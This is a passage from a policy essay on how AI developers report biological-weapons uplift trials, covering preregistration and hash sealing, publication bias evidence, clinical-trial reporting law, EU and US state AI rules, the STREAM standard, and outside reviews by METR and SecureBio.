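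For the sensitive parts, the developer could deposit the documents with a trusted body, as drug companies do with the FDA, or seal them cryptographically. To seal a plan, the developer runs the file through a hash function, which turns it into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing even a comma gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly recover the file from the string. The developer publishes the string on a dated public page and keeps the file. Later it gives the file to an auditor, who repeats the calculation and checks that the strings match. The developer should add a long random number to the file before hashing it, because otherwise someone who knew most of the plan could test guesses about the rest.

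A match proves that the file existed by that date, but not that the trial had yet to take place. Hong and colleagues used a technique that could help. An independent statistician assigned people to groups using random numbers from a public "beacon" run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The team had registered in advance the times from which it would take the numbers. Nobody could know those numbers beforehand, so the group assignments could not have existed when the team registered. Anyone with the list of participants and the published program could recompute the assignments.

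Sealing also lets a developer cheat by sealing ten plans for one trial, each naming a different main outcome, and opening only the one it likes. Suppose a model really does help, and each of ten independent outcomes has an 80% chance of showing significant uplift. The chance that at least one doesn't is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, so the developer would usually have a null result to present. To prevent this, the public page has to list every sealed plan with the number of its trial.

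### A plan without a result

A developer can do all this and still not report what it found. Researchers sometimes leave results unreported even when someone else knows that the study exists. Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences, an American programme, reviews proposals for survey experiments and runs the best ones. In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits traced 221 of its experiments from 2002 to 2012. About 60% of those with strong results were published, compared with 20% of those with null results. The gap arose mainly because researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results. Among the studies they wrote up, the result made no significant difference to the chance of publication.

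Of 26 researchers who explained by email why they had not written up a null result, 15 thought it had no chance of publication and 9 had given other work priority. Two later published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples. Franco and colleagues conclude that preregistration needs to come with incentives to report results. The bias against writing up null results may be weakening. *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments*, a follow-up on later projects from the same programme, found that researchers were still less likely to write up insignificant results, but by a substantially smaller margin.

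Voluntary registration has gaps too. *Registration of published randomized trials* combined eight studies of medical trials that began enrolling after 2005, when leading journals already required registration, and estimated that researchers had registered about 65% of the trials. The rate may well be lower among unpublished trials, which the estimate excludes.

Following a preregistered plan does little good if the developer can choose which finished trials to publish. Suppose it preregisters three trials of the same model, follows each plan exactly and publishes only the lowest result. If the true uplift ratio is 2.8 and each trial's estimated log ratio has a standard error of 0.35, the lowest of the three estimates will on average be about 0.85 standard errors below the true value. The published ratio will then typically be about 2.1, and a reader who compares the published trial with its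 plan will find nothing wrong.

Some journals have closed this gap with registered reports, in which they review a study's plan and decide whether to publish before anyone knows the result. According to *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, registered reports tend to contain fewer positive findings, and reviewers in one comparison rated their methods as more rigorous than those of ordinary papers. System cards have no editor who could commit to publication in advance. The developer runs the trial and publishes the card, so a publication date in its plan isn't binding unless a law or contract enforces it. When outsiders run the trial, a contract can guarantee their right to publish, but Paskov and colleagues note that researchers who depend on a developer may be unable to insist on one.

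Publicity can create some pressure to report a trial's results even without a formal duty to do so. By the time the laboratory trial of 153 novices ended, it was listed in a public registry, dozens of outside forecasters were being asked to predict its result, and staff at six AI companies had helped with it. Many people would have noticed if Hong and colleagues had never reported the result. A developer that pays twenty contractors to spend two days on a confidential task has no such audience, but registering the trial would at least give outsiders a specific result to ask for.

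## Should developers have to report every trial?

A compulsory reporting law would require a developer to register each uplift trial when the first participant starts work and to report the result to the public or a regulator by a fixed deadline, even if the result was alarming or the company had abandoned the trial. Preregistration limits how a developer can analyse a trial, while this duty would reveal that a trial was missing. It would also tell analysts how many trials there were, which they need to know to work out how far selective publication could have distorted the average.

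The law would need a broad definition of a trial, or developers could avoid reporting their work by calling it something else. Some of Anthropic's exercises with Mythos 5 had no control group, so a law limited to randomized comparisons would not cover them. A law that exempted pilots would not have covered Anthropic's eight-person laboratory trial. A safer definition would include any exercise in which people use a model on a dangerous task, or a harmless substitute for one, and the developer scores their work.

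### Medicine's reporting law

The United States has had a similar requirement for trials of drugs and medical devices since 2007. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act requires whoever is responsible for a trial, usually a company or a university, to register it on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. Results are generally due there within a year of the last measurement of the main outcome. A trial that stops early must still be reported if anyone has enrolled. The law exempts phase 1 trials, the small early studies that mainly test safety and dosage.

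Few trials met the deadline at first. Anderson, Chiswell and colleagues (2015), in *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov*, looked at 13,327 trials that ended between 2008 and 2012 and probably fell under the law. Of these, 13% had results on the site within a year of ending, and 38% had them by September 2013.

A federal rule that took effect in January 2017 spelled out which trials the law covered and extended the duty to report results to products that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved. It also required researchers to submit the trial's protocol and statistical plan with the results, so that readers could compare them. In *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due and found that researchers had reported results for 64% of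 them, including 41% on time. Two years later, the US health department's inspector general examined 72 trials funded by the National Institutes of Health and found that 25 had no reported results and 12 had reported late.

Weak enforcement probably explains part of this. The law allows fines of up to $10,000 a day, before adjustment for inflation, but the daily fines start only if a trial is still unreported 30 days after a formal government notice. The FDA sent its first notice in April 2021, more than 13 years after the law passed, and had fined nobody before then.

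Even so, the law made it possible for outsiders to identify overdue trials. DeVito's group at Oxford lists them on a website and names their sponsors, which nobody could do for uplift trials. If developers reported 64% of their uplift trials and hid the least convenient ones, the average reported ratio could be off by a factor of at most about 1.2. This assumes a standard error of 0.35 and the same true ratio in every trial.

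AI companies might comply better than the average medical sponsor. In DeVito and colleagues' data, the odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities and similar sponsors. But sponsors with many trials also reported on time far more often than those with few, and most AI developers have run only one or two.

A one-year deadline would be too long for AI, because Anthropic reported on Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview within eleven months. A deadline of weeks looks feasible, since the company's risk report of August 14, 2026 covered the period up to July 15, according to The Next Web.

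### What AI rules require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, probably comes closest to the drug law. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter requires them to send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, including the results of their risk evaluations, and lists human uplift studies as one possible evaluation method. They must also keep detailed records of their evaluations under the code and provide them if the Office asks. The public gets at most a summary, from which the company may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would undermine its safeguards.

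An alarming trial that informed the company's risk assessment should therefore reach the regulator. But the regulator might not learn of a trial that the company dropped halfway or ran as research outside the code's process, because the code does not call for a list of every trial the company starts.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its own safety framework, along with their results. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe the nature of each redaction and keep the full version for five years. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of risk from its internal use of models. None of these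 provisions requires a list of trials, and the developer writes both the framework and the summaries.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that found a fivefold uplift, withheld the result and then wrote that its model gave novices no meaningful help would probably break the law. But the state would have to learn about the trial to enforce this, most likely from an employee. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, but a contractor who spent two days on a confidential task may not know what the trial found.

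The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 was stricter in that it would have made developers keep records of specific tests and their results, in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. Later amendments replaced most of the act with language modelled on California's, and the version that takes effect in January 2027 does not appear to require a list of trials. Illinois's SB 315 is similar and probably allows similar redactions, but it adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. If the auditors check only whether a company follows its own framework, a company can pass without reporting unpublished trials if its framework doesn't mention them.

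Anthropic has proposed a stricter federal law. Its June 2026 framework for advanced AI (Anthropic, 2026) would require large developers to test for four kinds of catastrophic risk, including biological weapons, and publish a summary of the results. Developers would issue a risk report every six months and a system card for each model that was materially more capable than its predecessors or had materially weaker safeguards. They could redact trade secrets and dangerous details but would have to note the nature of each redaction. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted documents, question the developer and publish a review.

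Under the proposal, a risk report should allow a reader to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk to someone with access to everything the developer knows. A report that left out an alarming trial would usually fail that test. But the developer would still decide what gives a "representative picture" of its models, and the proposal does not require it to list its trials. The evaluator's right to unredacted documents would not fill this gap, because those documents contain only what the developer wrote down. However, an evaluator who asked how many trials the developer had started would be entitled to a reasonable answer.

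The gap would be easy to close because risk reports already cover all of a company's models, including ones it uses only internally. Each report could include a table of the uplift trials started since the previous report.

### What STREAM can and cannot see

McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a voluntary standard for how well developers describe their chemical and biological tests. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and arranged the standard as a checklist with six headings.

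| Heading | Examples of what the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Which results would confirm or rule out a dangerous capability |
| Construction and scoring | Number of questions, origin of the grading criteria, agreement between graders |
| Getting the model's best performance | Exact version tested, safeguards active during the test |
| Model performance | Average or maximum score, a measure of uncertainty |
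| Human comparison | Who the people were and how they scored, or why there were none |
| Interpretation | What would prove the conclusion wrong, time allowed to study the results before release, notable disagreements |

For each test in a model report, a grader marks how fully the developer has supplied each item on the list. Some items depend on the test. For example, the report should describe the people who graded the answers, or name the model if another model graded them. The grader can mark the items on interpretation once for the whole report. A high grade means only that the reporting is thorough, so a poor test can earn one if the developer describes it fully.

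Several of these items would have cleared up questions about the trials in Anthropic's cards. A clear measure of uncertainty would have shown what "±" meant, and a description of how Deloitte wrote the new rubric might have explained why Claude Sonnet 3.7's ratio fell.

The first version of STREAM, however, covers benchmarks, which are question sets that a model answers without human participants. McCaslin and colleagues give only preliminary guidance on uplift trials, in an appendix. Ho and Berg found that benchmarks were the only biological tests whose reported results readers could clearly interpret, so STREAM starts with the tests whose reporting least needed improvement.

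Extending STREAM to uplift trials would leave a bigger problem unsolved, because graders can mark only the tests that developers report. A developer could run three trials, report only the most reassuring one, describe it perfectly and get full marks. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that companies have tried several variants of a model on general benchmarks to get a better score, and they worry that something similar could happen with safety tests. They also note that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. Adding an item to STREAM for the number of trials of the same kind that the developer had started would help, although graders would have to trust the developer's figure.

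### Outside reviewers

Some developers now let outsiders examine unpublished evidence and publish a judgment on it. If the reviewers saw every trial and could report freely, the public might not need to see the trials themselves. Most of the experience so far comes from reviews of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

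The redactions considered in the first review of 2026 were minor. Anthropic had redacted five passages in a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. METR (2026) considered how much the company had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had weighed them fairly against the public interest, and whether any redaction affected METR's disagreements with the report. In the March version of the review, METR (2026) concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk.

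The second review showed that counting redactions is a poor way to measure how much evidence a report leaves out. It covered the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI that automates research. That part had no specific redactions for METR to judge, but it relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published, including an internal staff survey. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR adds that it did not consider whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate.

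The reviewers also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. The mistake was small, but readers with only Anthropic's summary could hardly have found it. METR wrote that, judging only by the evidence in the report, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

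METR's deepest investigation, from August to October 2026, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its overall conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also removed the analysis of what might slow progress down. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. In its summary of the redactions, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

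Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to move faster, which would increase the danger. This argument is reasonable for research methods but much weaker for uplift trials, because a group's average score on a weapons-planning exercise does not help a competitor train a better model.

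None of these three reviews was about weapons. For chemical and biological risks, Anthropic has turned to SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. SecureBio published a pilot review of the chemical and biological part of an earlier risk report, and by October 2026 it was reviewing the August one. The outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 cited the pilot as an example of what an assessor could do with all the unpublished data behind a risk judgment and answers to follow-up questions.

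However, SecureBio has weaker rights than METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access. Six METR employees are in the top tier, with company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risk, and they can publicly challenge its redactions. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where evaluators conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic could therefore prevent SecureBio, the reviewer best placed to notice a missing uplift trial, from writing about it. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the current review.

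The terms on which outside evaluators could publish were in dispute throughout the autumn. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed. But two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* said that as late as October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before had controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said that it did not seek approval over whole reports and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

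Control over wording can matter even when the findings stay the same. РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки* reports that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of an outside report on an incident at the AI company Hugging Face while the report was being prepared, and removed non-public data from it. The researchers said their main conclusions had not changed. But much of the dispute over uplift trials has been about tone and emphasis, including the use of words like "mild" and "limited".

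Outside review can't yet replace a duty to report every trial. Developers choose their reviewers and supply the evidence, and METR acknowledged after a pilot in 2025 that its practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, set up to keep the company to its public mission, can demand an outside audit of the risk reports, but The Next Web reported in August that the trust had not done so. Reviewers with a complete list of trials could ask for each result and would be much more likely to notice any that were missing.

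### Dangerous details and trade secrets

The most serious objection to publishing every trial is that some results could help an attacker. Task instructions, rubrics and participants' answers might all be useful to one. Even a score alone might draw attention to a model worth stealing or jailbreaking.

The developer could leave out the dangerous details and still report the effect size, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4. A registry entry for that trial might read: written biological task, early 2025, 8 to 10 people per group, average scores of 25% and 63%, standard deviations, completed as planned. It is harder to avoid drawing attention to a dangerous model, but a developer already draws that attention when it announces that its model has crossed a capability threshold. If the developer gets an alarming score before its safeguards are ready, the law could let it delay reporting until they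 are, up to a time limit.

Where even the averages are too sensitive, the entry can show that a result exists and that the developer has withheld it. The table of contents of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) lists one untitled appendix as redacted. Readers learn only that the appendix exists, but they would not learn even that much about an unlisted trial. Developers can often publish a partial account instead. Anthropic had its own model review the August report, and according to that review, the company could have published an abstract version of an incident it had redacted completely.

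Developers could instead report every trial to a regulator in confidence. Officials could then count the trials and notice when a developer changed its account of one, but this would not correct the public record by itself. The FDA had the full results of the antidepressant trials, yet doctors who read the journals still got a distorted picture. The regulator would therefore have to publish some of the information it received, such as the number of trials by each developer and the average effect.

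Confidential files also have to be kept safe. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved can see details of unreleased models, and they refer to the models by codename. Attackers still stole a key to public models from METR in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A government office holding every developer's weapons rubrics would be a more attractive target, so there is good reason to file only the scores there and leave the rubrics with the developer unless an inspector needs them.

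Trade secrets are a weaker objection. An entry could reveal to competitors that an unreleased model exists and roughly when it will appear. American drug law deals with a similar problem by letting companies delay reporting the results of trials of unapproved products for a limited time. An AI developer could likewise register a trial under a code name and add the model's name on release, or after six months if it hasn't released the model by then.

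Reporting would take little extra work, since the developer has to calculate the group averages anyway. The developer would have to explain pilots and failed trials, and might fear that journalists would seize on one high ratio from a test of ten people. Publishing the confidence interval next to the ratio would reduce that risk but probably not eliminate it.

### Who bears the burden and who benefits

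Heesen and Bright offer an argument for imposing such burdens even if researchers would rather not bear them. They start with the best case they can make against any policy to reduce publication bias. They imagine a scientist who only needs to know whether an effect is positive or negative, and who spends a little time on every result she reads. If journals print only results far from zero, a single published result nearly settles the question. Heesen and Bright prove that, with a strict enough standard for publication, reading the remaining results would take more of her time than it was worth, so she would be better off with publication bias.

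They call this case somewhat contrived. When the scientist needs to know the size of an effect, publishing everything is usually better. They simulated four such situations, varied how burdensome reading was, and compared a reader who corrects for the bias with a naive reader, who takes published results at face value. Full publication was better for the naive reader at every level of reading burden they tried in two of the situations, and at low levels in the other two. The naive reader always did worse under publication bias than the reader who corrected for it.

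Heesen and Bright argue that society funds science to get better policies, treatments or public understanding, not to satisfy scientists' curiosity. These benefits depend on go-betweens such as journalists and civil servants, who seldom know enough about a field to correct for missing studies. So it is fair, they argue, to make researchers bear some burdens for these readers' sake.

This applies well to uplift trials, because the main readers of system cards outside the industry include legislators, reporters and customers. Heesen and Bright's exception also offers developers little help, because it depends on a filter that lets through the most extreme results in both directions, and a developer that wants to look safe would hold back the extreme results that show high uplift. Developers have also run so few trials that a reader could get through all the results in an afternoon.

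Developers publish trial results to persuade the public that a model is safe to release, and the public would suffer most of the harm if those results were wrong. That seems a stronger reason for a duty to report every trial than the one Heesen and Bright give for academic science, even though a company might object that it is not a university and runs trials for its own purposes.

They claim only that there is a case for such policies, and they list side effects to weigh first. For example, a policy against publication bias could change what research people choose to do.

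### Would developers run fewer trials?

A developer that must publish every result may decide not to run a trial at all. Suppose a trial costs $1 million and has a 70% chance of a reassuring result, which would be worth $10 million because the company could use lighter safeguards. Publishing an alarming result would cost the company $30 million. If it can withhold an alarming result at no cost, the trial is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = $6 million on average, and the company runs it. If it must publish, the average value falls by 0.3 × 30 = $9 million to −$3 million, and the company doesn't run the trial. In this example, the requirement prevents the trial whenever publishing an alarming result would cost more than $20 million.

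A duty to report every trial could leave everyone worse off if it led developers to stop running trials. The public would lose the reassuring results that developers would have published anyway, and companies would not learn of alarming results, which they could have addressed by adding safeguards even if they never published them.

AI companies could respond to a reporting requirement by not running uplift trials, since they can release a model without one. Drug companies don't have this option because they need trials to get a drug approved, so the medical precedent doesn't cover it.

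On the other hand, few trials remain for a reporting requirement to discourage. By mid-2026, the system cards for nine leading companies' flagship models contained no uplift trials, even though no law required developers to publish every result.

A government could counter the incentive by treating untested models as dangerous. A company that ran no trial would then have to apply the strict safeguards anyway, so an alarming result would cost it less. If the cost fell from $30 million to $10 million, the trial in the example would be worth 6 − 0.3 × 10 = $3 million, and the company would run it even though it had to publish the result.

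The more direct remedy is a duty to test. Anthropic's proposal includes one, with penalties for companies that fail to carry out required evaluations, but it doesn't specify uplift trials, so a developer might satisfy it with automated tests. A duty to run uplift trials would also need to set a minimum size, because otherwise a developer could comply with ten people per group. A developer would need 154 people per group to clear a model whose true ratio was 2. Paying all 308 participants $100 an hour for two days' work would cost about $490,000, which is less than 0.1% of the $500 million in annual AI revenue above which Anthropic would apply its rules. The time needed to recruit the participants and grade their work would be a greater burden, so it would make sense to require a trial only when a model was materially more capable than the company's earlier ones.

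Someone other than the developer would have to choose or approve the task, because a developer could otherwise meet the duty with an impossibly hard one. One way to do this would be to require developers by law to supply their models, without the usual safeguards, to trials run by outside organisations, as the trial of 153 novices was. No company could then avoid an alarming result by declining to test for it.
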